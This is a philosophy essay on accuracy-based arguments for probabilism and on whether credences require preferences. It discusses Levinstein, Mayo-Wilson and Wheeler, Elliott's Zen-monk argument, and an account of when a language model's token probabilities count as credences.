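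Pettigrew and Briggs's dominance argument doesn't require anyone to minimize expected inaccuracy, which they present as an advantage. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because their theorem assumes a strictly proper measure, and strict propriety is a condition on expected inaccuracy. A measure adapted to someone who weights risks differently will not generally satisfy that condition, and she can reject the theorem's premise for the same reason that she rejects Greaves and Wallace's rule of choice.

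## Is accuracy just a utility function under another name?

If we replaced "inaccuracy" with "loss" throughout the accuracy arguments for probabilism and conditionalization, every theorem would remain true. The credences would be the options, and the worlds would be the circumstances that the chooser can't control. The rules of choice come from decision theory, where they apply to someone because she cares about the losses. A sceptic can therefore say that accuracy arguments still depend on preferences, and only replace a preference for money with a preference for being right.

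Strict propriety makes the charge more serious. The accuracy arguments rely on it, but two of the most natural measures of distance from the truth, the absolute-value score and straight-line distance, don't have it. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, doubts that anyone could justify it by reflecting on accuracy alone. He shows that strict propriety follows almost immediately if we measure a credence by the practical losses it leads to.

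### Averaging over choices

In Levinstein's example, a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain either way, so her extra loss is 3 if she leaves the umbrella by mistake and 2 if she takes it by mistake. If her credence in rain is p, her expected extra loss is 3p if she leaves it and 2(1 − p) if she takes it, so she should take it if p is above 2/5.

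Any choice between acting on X and not acting on it has this structure. We can rescale the losses from the two possible mistakes so that they add up to 1, with a loss of t for wrongly acting and 1 − t for wrongly not acting. For the umbrella, t is 2/5. Someone with credence p in X expects to lose (1 − p)t by acting and p(1 − t) by not acting. Acting is therefore better exactly when p is above t, so t is also her threshold for acting.

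A single choice is a crude test of a credence, because credences of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead the woman to take her umbrella. But suppose she doesn't know which choice she will face, and every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

1. If X is false, she makes a mistake whenever t is below p, and it costs her t. Her average loss is the integral of t from 0 to p, which is p²/2.
2. If X is true, she makes a mistake whenever t is above p, and it costs her 1 − t. Her average loss is the integral of 1 − t from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2.

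These are half the quadratic scores. The squares appear because a credence further from the truth leads to more mistakes, and the additional mistakes bring larger losses.

The derivation also explains strict propriety. Suppose her credence is 0.8 and she considers acting on 0.7 instead. This would change her decision only when the threshold t is between 0.7 and 0.8, where she would fail to act although she expects acting to be better by 0.8 − t. Averaged over all the choices she might face, her expected loss is 0.005, which is half of 0.1². Acting on any other credence would also change some of her decisions, always for the worse by her own estimate.

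The statistician Mark Schervish proved the general result in 1989. Let m(t) be the probability density of facing a choice with threshold t, multiplied by the expected stakes of such a choice. The average loss is the integral of (1 − t)m(t) from p to 1 if X is true, and the integral of t·m(t) from 0 to p if X is false. Joyce used this same function m to construct strictly proper rules, and here it describes the choices she expects to face and their stakes. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic rule gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The spherical rule gives a threshold of 1/2 about 2.8 times as much weight as one near 0 or 1, so it suits someone who mostly needs to know whether X is more likely than not.

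Conversely, every continuous, strictly proper rule comes from some such weighting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The absolute-value rule doesn't come from one, because m(t) would have to be 1/t to produce its scores for falsehoods but 1/(1 − t) to produce its scores for truths.

The result is strictly proper only if m is positive almost everywhere. Levinstein gives the example of a homeowner wondering whether his house will burn down. The difference between a credence of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 matters a great deal to his insurance decisions, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. If he were certain that none of his choices would ever depend on the latter difference, his practical losses would give him no reason to prefer either credence to the other.

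### Who needs the practical losses?

Levinstein concludes that a practically rational person will value her credences by a strictly proper rule, and that the right rule for her depends on the decisions she expects to face. He still thinks we can partly separate epistemic value from practical value, because we can evaluate a credence without mentioning any particular decision. But on his view, accuracy is ultimately valuable because it is useful.

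Levinstein's argument for strict propriety can't complete Joyce's argument for probabilism, because it would assume the conclusion. Levinstein assumes from the start that the agent maximizes expected utility and has coherent credences, since she would otherwise be open to a Dutch book.

His construction supports a practical argument for probabilism without that assumption. Suppose the man with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain acts on a proposition whenever his credence in it is above the threshold. If he faces one random choice about each proposition, his average losses add up to 0.26 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they would add up to 0.25. This resembles a Dutch book argument without the bookmaker, and it is still pragmatic because it depends on the man minding the losses.

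A defender of pure accuracy can answer that Schervish's theorem doesn't show what the scores measure. A taxi meter can express a distance in pounds, but that doesn't make distance a kind of fare. Levinstein agrees that strict propriety may have a satisfactory defence that doesn't appeal to practical considerations. Joyce's argument from chances and Ramsey's remark about toadstools are attempts at such a defence, and neither mentions decisions.

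Almost the same derivation also works without practical losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gabrielle Kerbel, who builds on Sophie Horowitz's idea that credences license guesses. Suppose someone with credence p in X must guess either that X is true or that a coin with a known chance x of heads will land heads. She should guess X if p is above x. We give her 1 for a true guess and 0 for a false one, then average her score over all values of x, weighted equally.

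If X is true, she can expect an average of p + (1 − p²)/2, which is (1 − p)²/2 short of the most she could get. If X is false, she can expect (1 − p²)/2, which is p²/2 short of the most she could get. These shortfalls are the same as before, but they now measure missed truths instead of practical losses. The proposal still assumes that only true guesses count and that each value of x deserves equal weight. These are assumptions about what is epistemically valuable, but neither involves money or umbrellas, so the quadratic score doesn't have to come from practical utility.

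### Bets and fines

De Finetti proposed two tests for coherence. Credences pass the first if they avoid a sure loss in bets, and the second if no rival forecasts are certain to receive a smaller quadratic penalty. The same credences pass both tests. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which the tests still agree when another strictly proper rule replaces the quadratic one. The forecasting test has no opponent, so it avoids questions about why someone would trade with a person who wants to exploit her.

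But Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) point out in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* that de Finetti's forecaster pays her fines in some currency. A scoring rule gives her an incentive to be honest only if she cares about the payments in the right way. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.8, and a fine hurts her in proportion to its square. Her best forecast is then the x that minimizes 0.8(1 − x)⁴ + 0.2x⁴, which is about 0.61. If she doesn't mind fines at all, she has no reason to announce one number rather than another.

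We can deal with the problem of large fines by rewarding her with tickets for a lottery with a single prize. Each extra ticket raises her chance of winning by the same amount, so she values every ticket equally if she maximizes expected utility, but the method still requires her to want the prize.

Joyce's version removes the payment. A credence of 0.8 in a falsehood has a quadratic score of 0.64 whether or not anyone announces it or pays for it. Using a scoring rule to measure accuracy therefore doesn't presuppose a forecaster who values the payoff, though using one as an incentive does. But the payments also gave the scores a meaning. We can add up fines because they are amounts of money, and we can average over lottery tickets because of how the forecaster values chances of the prize. Without payments, we need another reason to add and average the scores.

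### Where do the numbers come from?

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use "epistemic puritanism" for the view that epistemic value is independent of anyone's preferences. They argue that a puritan can't justify treating epistemic value as a number.

In ordinary decision theory, the justification comes from a representation theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over prizes and over lotteries that award the prizes with given chances. The main conditions are as follows:

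- Totality: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to a banana, she prefers an orange to a banana.
- Continuity: no prize is infinitely better than another, so that a small enough risk of the worst prize is always worth taking for a chance of the best.
- Independence: if she prefers an orange to an apple, she prefers a coin toss for an orange or a banana to a coin toss for an apple or a banana.

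If her preferences satisfy these conditions and some technical ones, there are utilities for the prizes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

This uniqueness matters because a ranking alone doesn't determine expectations. The Brier score and its square root, which is the straight-line distance from the truth, always give the same accuracy ranking of credences at a given world. But suppose a woman has credences of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in not-X, and compares them with credences of 1 and 0. Her expected Brier score is 0.18 for her own credences and 0.20 for the extreme ones, so she should keep hers. If we take square roots before averaging, the expected scores are about 0.25 and 0.14, and she should switch. Since strict propriety is a condition on expected scores, it presupposes that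 one of these scales is the right one to average. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that accuracy theorists need a "bridge principle" linking expected epistemic value to how a person ought to value credences, and that the only good support for it comes from preferences.

This objection does less damage to the dominance argument for probabilism than to arguments that average accuracy scores. Dominance compares two sets of credences at one world at a time, so taking the square root of every score makes no difference to it. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain still beat 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains. The argument therefore needs only a ranking of credences at each world, as long as it agrees with the ranking given by some continuous, strictly proper measure. Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalization and Joyce's argument for strict propriety both average the scores, so the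 objection applies to them in full.

But even a ranking requires comparisons between different propositions, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler have a stronger point here. Suppose two propositions are true, one about mechanics and one about genetics. Alison has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in them, and Bill has 0.6 and 0.4. Many people would hesitate to say that either is more accurate. If Alison and Bill were exactly equally accurate, a slight improvement to either should break the tie. Carole has 0.4 and 0.61, so she is more accurate than Alison. Yet it still isn't obvious that she is more accurate than Bill, which suggests that Alison's and Bill's accuracy is incomparable rather than equal.

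The dominance argument needs such comparisons. If the incoherent man lowers both credences from 0.6 to 0.5 and it rains, his credence in rain becomes less accurate and his credence in no rain becomes more accurate. This is an improvement only if the gain outweighs the loss. More generally, any change to a credence in a proposition that could be true or false makes it less accurate in some world. If gains on one proposition could never outweigh losses on another, dominance would show only that people should be certain of tautologies and give zero credence to contradictions. It would not show that credences in rain and no rain should add up to 1.

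To avoid weighing gains against losses, one could compare two people's credences by counting the propositions on which each is closer to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the first person can then beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Suppose all three propositions in the table are true.

| | Mechanics | Genetics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
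| Bill | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carole | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Bill is closer to the truth than Alison on two of the three propositions, Carole is closer than Bill on two, and Alison is closer than Carole on two. Adding up squared errors removes this cycle and ranks Bill first (0.88), then Carole (1.02), then Alison (1.06). But adding them with equal weights treats the propositions as equally important, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler deny that truth alone can settle whether they are.

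Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also argue that adding up squared errors violates independence. If Alison has credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in two truths and Bill has 1/4 and 1/2, her total error is 0.625 and his is 0.8125. Now mix each set with credences of 1 and 0, giving the original credences a weight of only 1/25. Her error rises to 0.980 and his to 0.961, so their order reverses. This is a problem only if we treat a lottery between two sets of credences as a set of credences somewhere in between, and that seems wrong. Having an equal chance of a credence of 1 or a credence of 0 isn't the same as having a credence of 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would ask what justifies averaging the scores in such a lottery, which is a fair question, but their example doesn't show that averaging is incoherent.

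Joyce's remarks on vagueness suggested the best answer to the problem of comparisons. On every weighting, some coherent credences dominate the man's, though the recommended replacements differ from one weighting to another. Pettigrew answers Bronfman by letting each person adopt her own measure. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that accuracy then depends on subjective interests, and that the theory is no longer distinct from ordinary decision theory.

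Calling accuracy a utility function under another name seems too strong. A reasoner can decide that errors about mechanics count twice as much as errors about genetics without giving any weight to money or happiness, so Pettigrew's premises still contain no practical utility. But they do contain a value function, which on his view is the reasoner's own.

### Importance that depends on the facts

Accuracy is not just another utility function, because a person can't care about it in whatever way she likes. Strict propriety rules out weights that depend on which world is actual. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that importance often does depend on what else is true. For example, Lyndon Johnson nearly lost the election that took him to the US Senate. The details of his boyhood seem to deserve more weight in worlds where he won and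 became president than in worlds where he lost.

Ana's credences about the weather show why this causes trouble. Suppose errors about rain count three times as much if the barometer falls. Her credence is 0.3 in rain with a falling barometer and 0.1 in rain with a steady one, so the weighted probability of rain is 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. Her credences in dry weather are 0.2 with a falling barometer and 0.4 with a steady one, so its weighted probability is 3 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 1. The expected score of a credence x in rain is therefore (1 − x)² + x², which is lowest at 0.5. Ana's actual credence in rain is 0.4, so she would expect to do better by moving to 0.5, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

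Levinstein's general proof uses the same effect. If we move probability between two worlds that agree about X but in which X has different weights, the credence in X stays the same, but the credence with the best expected score changes. His theorem covers differentiable measures that multiply each credence's ordinary score by a weight and add up the results. It leaves open whether a measure could reflect importance in some other way.

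In a practical decision, varying stakes needn't distort Ana's credences, because her credences and utilities are separate. She can keep her credence of 0.4 in rain and let her utilities reflect that a mistake would be worse if the barometer falls. When the credence is what she is choosing, this extra importance can only affect that choice, so it moves her credence away from her evidence. This is a reason to exclude such importance from a measure of accuracy, and so one way accuracy differs from an ordinary utility.

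Levinstein thinks this exclusion has a drawback. It can be rational to take a job that is certain to pay less than another, because it may offer more leisure. Similarly, a set of credences that is certain to be less accurate than another might make up for this in epistemic importance, unless accuracy is all that matters epistemically, as veritists hold.

### A goal or a standard

Accuracy theorists often write as though reasoners pursue accuracy. According to Konek and Levinstein in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, accuracy-first epistemologists hold that epistemic norms bind us because following them helps us to be accurate. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr describes a similar project of using decision theory to explain what it means to aim at truth. If accuracy is one of the reasoner's goals, the sceptic is right that the arguments rely on a preference.

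But accuracy can also be a standard by which we judge credences, whatever the reasoner wants. If a calculator displays 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, the answer is wrong even though the calculator has no preferences. A student who deliberately fails an exam has still given wrong answers. The difference between a goal and a standard also matters when a credence can change the fact it is about, since someone with accuracy as a goal might try to make the world fit her credences rather than the reverse.

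The dominance theorem requires neither reading. Given a measure, it follows mathematically that 0.5 and 0.5 are less inaccurate than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains. The readings matter when we infer that the man's credences are irrational. If he wants accuracy, the inference is easy, because a better means to his end is available. But then it applies only where he wants accuracy. Someone who doesn't care how many blades of grass are on her lawn could be certain that the number is odd and also certain that it is even, without frustrating any desire. Probabilism is supposed to count her credences as irrational too, so its defenders need the standard. They must then hold that a set of credences is defective if another is certain to be closer to the truth, and treat this as a principle about good representation rather than about getting what one wants. The principle is plausible, but they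 can't simply borrow it from decision theory.

Joyce's two arguments about which measures are legitimate differ in the same way. His argument from chances needs only a standard. It requires that the measure not rule out credences that fit the known chances, and this doesn't depend on what anyone wants. His further step to strict propriety assumes that someone who expects other credences to be more accurate has a reason to give up her own. This reads most naturally as a claim about a person who is trying to be accurate. It could be restated as a claim about fit, on which credences are defective if they imply that others are closer to the truth, but the restated claim needs its own defence.

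Given the doctor's credences, her plan to move to 0.7 or 0.3 has an expected score of 0.17, while conditionalizing has an expected score of 0.16. This arithmetic holds even if she doesn't care about either score. Her plan can therefore fall short of a standard for fitting her credences, but that gives her a motive to change it only if she wants her later credences to be accurate. The dominance argument for conditionalization also adds accuracy now to accuracy later. If the weights on the two times are supposed to be hers, the argument requires her to have a view about how much each matters.

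Suppose a weather program has credences but no preferences. If its credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the standard applies to it as it does to the man. On every weighting of the two propositions, some other credences would be more accurate whether or not it rained. But Pettigrew's answer to Bronfman doesn't work here, because the program has no measure of its own to determine which coherent credences would be an improvement. Either some measure is correct for everyone, or the program's credences are defective even though no particular replacement is better.

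This gap matters less if the program is already coherent. Its own credences then have the lowest expected inaccuracy on every strictly proper measure, so it doesn't matter whose we use. For plain beliefs, the choice of values does matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who gains R from a true belief and loses W from a false one maximizes expected epistemic utility by believing a proposition only if her credence in it is at least W/(R + W). With a credence of 0.65, she should believe it if R is 2 and W is 3 (a threshold of 0.6), but suspend judgment if R is 1 and W is 2 (a threshold of about 0.67). A reasoner that wants nothing has no view about how bad error is compared with ignorance, so someone else would have to supply the threshold.

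## Can something have credences and no preferences at all?

The weather program, which has no preferences and assigns 0.6 to both rain and no rain, violates probabilism only if those numbers are credences. A bathroom scale that shows two different weights for the same person is faulty but not irrational, because its readings aren't opinions. If having a credence consists partly in having preferences, the program's numbers aren't opinions either, and accuracy norms don't apply to them. So we need to know whether a reasoner could have credences without preferences before we can decide whether it could meet accuracy norms without them.

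Philosophers have long tied credences to preferences. Frank Ramsey thought that the degree of a belief was roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls such accounts preference-centric and defends them against the objection that they rule out a believer who wants nothing.

### The betting formula

Consider a bet that pays $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. According to expected utility theory, its utility for someone with credences C is

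U(bet) = C(X) × U($1) + C(not-X) × U($0).

If her two credences add up to 1, we can rearrange this into what Elliott calls the betting formula:

C(X) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

Ana's credence that tomorrow will be dry is the position of the bet's utility between the utility of getting nothing and that of getting the prize. She was indifferent between a book, worth 6 to her, and a bet that would win her a concert ticket, worth 10, if tomorrow is dry and nothing otherwise, so the formula gives (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6. The choice of utility scale makes no difference. If we add 5 to all her utilities and then double them, we get (22 − 10) / (30 − 10), which is still 0.6.

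Preference-centred accounts use this connection in different ways. Bruno de Finetti inferred a person's credences from the prices at which they would bet. Ramsey and Leonard Savage used representation theorems to derive credences from a whole pattern of preferences. David Lewis asked which credences and utilities together make the best sense of a person's behaviour and evidence.

The formula can't be a complete definition of credence, because its derivation assumes that the credences in X and not-X add up to 1. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 in each. If the prize is worth 10 to him and winning nothing is worth 0, his bet is worth 6, and the formula gives 0.6. But if we add 5 to both values, making them 15 and 5, his bet is worth 9 + 3 = 12, and the formula gives 0.7. Ramsey thought that people could have incoherent credences like these, since he argued that a bookmaker could exploit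 them.

### A monk who wants nothing

Suppose someone values every outcome equally, at k. Any bet is then also worth k to her, so the betting formula gives (k − k) / (k − k), which is 0/0. Her preferences are the same whether her credence in X is 0.1 or 0.9.

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave this problem its best-known form. They imagined a Zen monk who gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. He wouldn't bet on it, because he is indifferent among all things. If such a monk is possible, they argued, any account that makes preferences part of the concept of credence is wrong. They also criticised the accounts of de Finetti, Ramsey, Lewis and others separately, and concluded that we should treat credence as a primitive concept. On this view, we understand credence through its place in our best theory of rational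 belief and decision, rather than by defining it in terms of something else.

Elliott sees no obvious contradiction in a person without preferences, though one could object that the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott also argues that ruling out the monk wouldn't help, because ordinary preferences can leave credences open too. If Ana had preferences about only three things, and ranked the concert ticket first, the concert ticket if dry second and nothing third, her credence in dry weather could be 0.6 or 0.9. To find out which, we would need to know how she ranks the bet against something like the book. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that people have preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, and that they distinguish infinitely many states. James Joyce has described such proofs of uniqueness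 as "mostly smoke and mirrors".

### Other things that confidence does

David Christensen finds it suspicious to define credences by their connection to preferences alone, since they are connected to so many other things. His objection doesn't require a person without preferences. Confidence affects people in ways that don't involve weighing costs and benefits. A woman who is confident that people will like her may do well socially as a result, and an athlete who doubts that he will succeed may perform badly. Elliott adds the placebo effect as another example. Credences also respond to evidence.

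The monk could have most of these connections. He could become more confident of snow when clouds gather, and a sugar pill he trusted might cure his headache. He might even give an honest forecast out of habit if someone asked him for one. It is natural to say that he has credences.

In Galen Strawson's story, the Weather Watchers care what the weather does but aren't disposed to do anything about it. According to Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, the story is aimed mainly at the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act, and it succeeds. But the Watchers have desires, so they aren't examples of believers without preferences.

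If a preference is a disposition to choose, the Watchers have none, and the betting formula can't assign them credences. But the formula still works if a preference is an attitude towards ways the world might be. Suppose a Watcher values sunshine at 10, cloud at 7 and rain at 0. She is indifferent between cloud for certain and an arrangement in which it will be sunny if a front has passed and rainy otherwise. Her credence that the front has passed is then 0.7, though she can't place a bet. Similarly, a program disconnected from everything it could control might still have preferences.

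### Which views does the monk refute?

Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences but are both completely indifferent. Since their preferences are the same, Elliott accepts that the case refutes the view that a person's preferences at a time always fix her credences at that time. But he doubts that the leading preference-centred authors ever held this view.

Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences. He proposed a psychological law that people multiply the goods and bads at stake by a fraction, which he called the degree of belief. This gives a way to measure a belief that influences a choice, but it doesn't imply that the belief is nothing more than the choice. Savage presented his axioms as an idealized theory of rational behaviour and recognised that real people violate them. Peter Walley defended a behavioural interpretation of probability, but he required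 only that beliefs bring certain dispositions with them and wrote that "there may be more to them than that".

Patrick Maher's view is harder to reconcile with the monk. In a 1993 book he treated credences and utilities as a device for interpreting someone's preferences. Every set of credences fits the monk's preferences equally well, so Maher could conclude that there is no fact about which credences the monk has. Accuracy norms would then have nothing to apply to. He could instead use other criteria to choose between the interpretations, which Elliott thinks is the better answer.

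Lewis's account includes such criteria. It looks for credences and utilities that make sense of what a person does, and what she would do if she learned various things. When several interpretations do this equally well, it favours the one that would be most reasonable for someone with her evidence and way of life. The monk would remain indifferent whatever he learned, so the first test can't distinguish between interpretations. But he can see Everest, so the second test favours a high credence that it is there.

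Elliott finds this insufficient. It seems possible for Zee and Zed to have the same experiences and evidence but slightly different credences, and no appeal to what is reasonable can tell them apart. The method also creates a problem for assessing the monk's rationality. An interpreter who can only ask which credences would be reasonable will never attribute credences of 0.6 in snow and 0.6 in no snow to him, because a coherent alternative will always be more charitable. A believer without preferences would then satisfy probabilism simply because nobody could ever have grounds to say that he didn't.

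Lewis later proposed interpreting brain states by what they do in typical members of a species, so that an unusual individual could have beliefs that didn't rationalize his own behaviour. Elliott uses a similar idea, but adds a different kind of counterfactual.

### A robot with two compartments

Elliott asks what preferences Zee and Zed would have if they kept their credences but their desires changed. Suppose Zee has a credence of 0.6 that tomorrow will be dry, Zed has a credence of 0.7, and both acquire Ana's desires. Zee would be indifferent between the book and a gamble that yields the concert ticket if tomorrow is dry, because each is worth 6 to him. Zed would prefer the gamble, because it is worth 7 to him. Their credences therefore differ in the preferences they would produce, even if neither monk ever comes to want anything.

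Elliott uses a see-through robot called Robo to explain how this could fix someone's credences. Robo's head has two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", and each can be in many different states. Its designers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory.

1. We hold the "bel" compartment in one state, vary the "des" compartment through all its states, and record the preferences that each combination would produce.
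2. For each possible set of credences, we work out which preferences the decision theory would allow it to produce when combined with different utilities.
3. We match each state of the "bel" compartment with the set of credences that produces the same collection of preferences.

A state can't match two different sets of credences. If the two sets differ in their credence in X, we can choose a prize worth 1, a booby prize worth 0 and a third outcome whose utility equals the first set's credence in X. Someone with the first set is indifferent between the third outcome and a bet that pays the prize if X is true and the booby prize if it's false, but someone with the second set isn't. So each set produces at least one pattern of preferences that the other can't. Elliott doesn't claim to have proved this for every decision theory, but he expects it to hold for any close enough to expected utility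 theory.

Elliott's account is a realist form of functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, and a realist adds that there really is an internal state with that role. On this view, a monk without preferences can have credences, just as a glass that nobody has dropped can be fragile. The account also applies to human minds, which don't follow any decision theory exactly. A state counts as a credence if it plays the right role closely enough in a typical, well-functioning human being, so a person can still have beliefs that no longer affect his choices in the normal way.

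This is a good answer to the monk. But it ties credences to possible preferences instead of actual ones, and some reasoners may not have possible preferences in the relevant sense.

### Does the connection to preferences deserve special weight?

Christensen's objection remains, because Robo's interpreters considered only the effects of beliefs on preferences. Elliott agrees that other roles matter, but gives them less weight. In his illustration, a state earns 3 points for playing a first role, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and it needs at least 4 points to be a credence. The first role isn't enough on its own, but no state can qualify without it, since the other two add up to only 3. Elliott thinks the connection to preferences is like the first role, so a state that isn't connected to preferences in the right way "just ain't partial belief".

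Whether a reasoner with no connection to preferences can have credences depends on the weights. If each role were worth 2 points, a state could qualify as a credence by responding properly to evidence and playing one other role. Elliott therefore needs to justify his weights, and he gives two arguments for them.

First, he describes a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but behaves as if there were one. We interpret the child as confident that the werewolf is there, so a credence's connection to behaviour seems to matter more than its connection to evidence. But the child wants to avoid werewolves. The case shows which connection we trust when the two conflict, and that conflict can't arise in someone without desires.

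The second, more serious argument is about measurement. Accuracy arguments square the differences between credences and truth values, which makes no sense if beliefs can only be ranked as stronger or weaker. The betting formula explains why we can use numbers, and Elliott thinks no other explanation is as good. He mentions several alternatives, including one that uses comparisons of confidence instead of preferences.

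A few comparisons aren't enough to determine exact credences. The doctor in the earlier example has credences of 0.4 in each of the two cases where the test is right and 0.1 in each of the two where it misleads. A colleague with credences of 0.35 and 0.15 would rank all the propositions built from these four cases in the same order. But after conditionalizing on a positive result, the doctor would have a credence of 0.8 in infection and her colleague 0.7.

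Comparisons with a fair 100-ticket lottery can narrow down a doctor's credence that her patient is infected and will test positive. If she is more confident of this than that one of the first 39 tickets will win, but less confident of it than that one of the first 41 will, her credence is between 0.39 and 0.41. More tickets would give a more precise answer. She doesn't need to want a prize to make these comparisons. The method also works for some people with incoherent credences. If a man is exactly as confident that it will rain as he is that one of the first 60 tickets will win, and equally confident that it won't rain, he has a credence of 0.6 in each, although coherent credences would sum to 1.

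This method assumes that the person has orderly opinions about the lottery, and that equal confidence in two propositions means equal credence. Elliott has argued elsewhere that such accounts don't fully explain how we measure belief, especially in people who aren't ideally rational. But the betting formula also relies on idealizations, and it failed for the man with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 when we moved the zero point. So the need to measure credences doesn't by itself show that they depend on preferences.

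### When is a number in a language model a credence?

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, but these probabilities aren't obviously credences. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) offer an account of when such a model has beliefs and how strong they are, without mentioning preferences.

Hofweber and colleagues begin with the difference between believing and carrying information. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. If someone imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective just because it is false, but a belief with the same content would be. Hofweber and colleagues therefore take truth to be the standard of correctness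 for belief.

This leads them to deny that a pre-trained model, which is trained only to predict text, generally has beliefs. Such a model might represent the world to predict text better. But if a simpler, false picture of the world produced better predictions, nothing would be wrong with that picture by the standard that governs the model's training. The same would be true if the model's picture happened to be accurate.

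Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which truth could become the standard for a model's states. Developers can have people rate the model's answers for truthfulness and adjust the model so that its answers get higher ratings. They can also connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is there, or train it on text they have chosen for being true. Hofweber and colleagues recognise that raters reward what they believe, which may not be true, and that a camera shows only how things appear.

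The third way implies that two identical models can differ in whether they have beliefs. If two companies train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because it is reliable and the other because it is cheap, the first model may have beliefs while the second has none, since only the first company selected the text for its truth. People who think that beliefs depend only on what happens inside a system will find this hard to accept. But functions often depend on history in this way. For example, a stone that a river has worn into the shape of a chisel doesn't have the function of cutting, because nobody made or chose it for that purpose.

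To measure the strength of a model's beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues consider its possible answers to the question "Is it the case that X?". Let A be the total probability of the answers that assent to X, such as "yes" and "indeed", and D the total probability of those that dissent. The model's credence in X is then

C(X) = A / (A + D).

Suppose a model is asked whether X is true, and gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.09 to other ways of assenting, 0.06 to ways of dissenting and 0.40 to answers that avoid the question. Excluding the answers that avoid the question, its credence in X is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. The probability of "yes" alone would be far too low, because the model may avoid the question for reasons unrelated to how strongly it believes X. This measure also excludes phrases such as "I am quite sure", so that one can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its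 credences.

The definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent. If the same model assents to not-X with probability 0.12 and dissents with probability 0.48, its credence in not-X is 0.2, and the two credences add up to 1.1. This is an advantage, since probabilism couldn't be a norm for models if the definition guaranteed that they satisfied it. But the method captures only the beliefs that show in a model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to its beliefs.

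They then apply Joyce's accuracy argument to models that aim at truth, and conclude that such models ought to have probabilistic credences. Their argument doesn't require a model to want anything, because truth is a standard for the model's states and need not be one of its goals.

Hofweber and colleagues are less willing to apply conditionalization, because they can't identify anything that counts as evidence for present language models. They seem right that when developers edit a model to change its beliefs, the change isn't a rational response by the model. But the text that a user gives the model is a better candidate for evidence, and Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence by communicating with others. If a user tells a model that the barometer has fallen and then asks whether it will rain, the model's probability for "yes" may change without any editing. One could then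 compare the new credence with the one that conditionalization requires.

In the first of the three ways, human raters can reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant as well as truthful. A model that acquires beliefs through this training may also acquire dispositions to produce some results rather than others, which some philosophers would count as preferences. Training on carefully chosen text or on images would give a clearer example of belief without preferences.

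### Pure predictors

A pure predictor produces probabilities from data, and no part of it ranks outcomes or chooses between them. Suppose the weather program is a pure predictor and prints 0.7 for rain. The accounts disagree about whether that number could be a credence.

| Account of credence | Does the monk have credences? | Does the weather program? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences determine credences | No | No |
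| The best interpretation of behaviour and evidence determines them (Lewis) | Yes, those that fit his evidence | Perhaps, but never incoherent ones |
| Credences are states that would produce certain preferences, given desires (Elliott) | Yes | Doubtful |
| Beliefs are representations with truth as their standard (Hofweber and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if its states represent the weather and its training selects them for truth |
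| Credence is a primitive concept (Eriksson and Hájek) | Yes | Undecided |

On Elliott's account, the weather program differs from the monk because it lacks anything like a "des" compartment. Robo has one even when it contains no desires, so we can ask what would happen if the compartment's state changed, which we can't ask about the program. Engineers could connect the program to a second one that decides whether to close a road, so that its 0.7 would affect choices as a credence of 0.7 does. But they could also make the second program treat every output x as 1 − x, so that 0.7 would act like a credence of 0.3. Nothing inside the weather program makes either connection the right one, whereas in a human being the way beliefs and desires interact is already settled.

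Elliott's definition covers only human beings, so he could extend it in different ways. He might say the right connection is the one the engineers intended. But then the program's output would count as a credence only because of how the engineers planned to use it, which makes it look more like an entry in an almanac than the program's own opinion.

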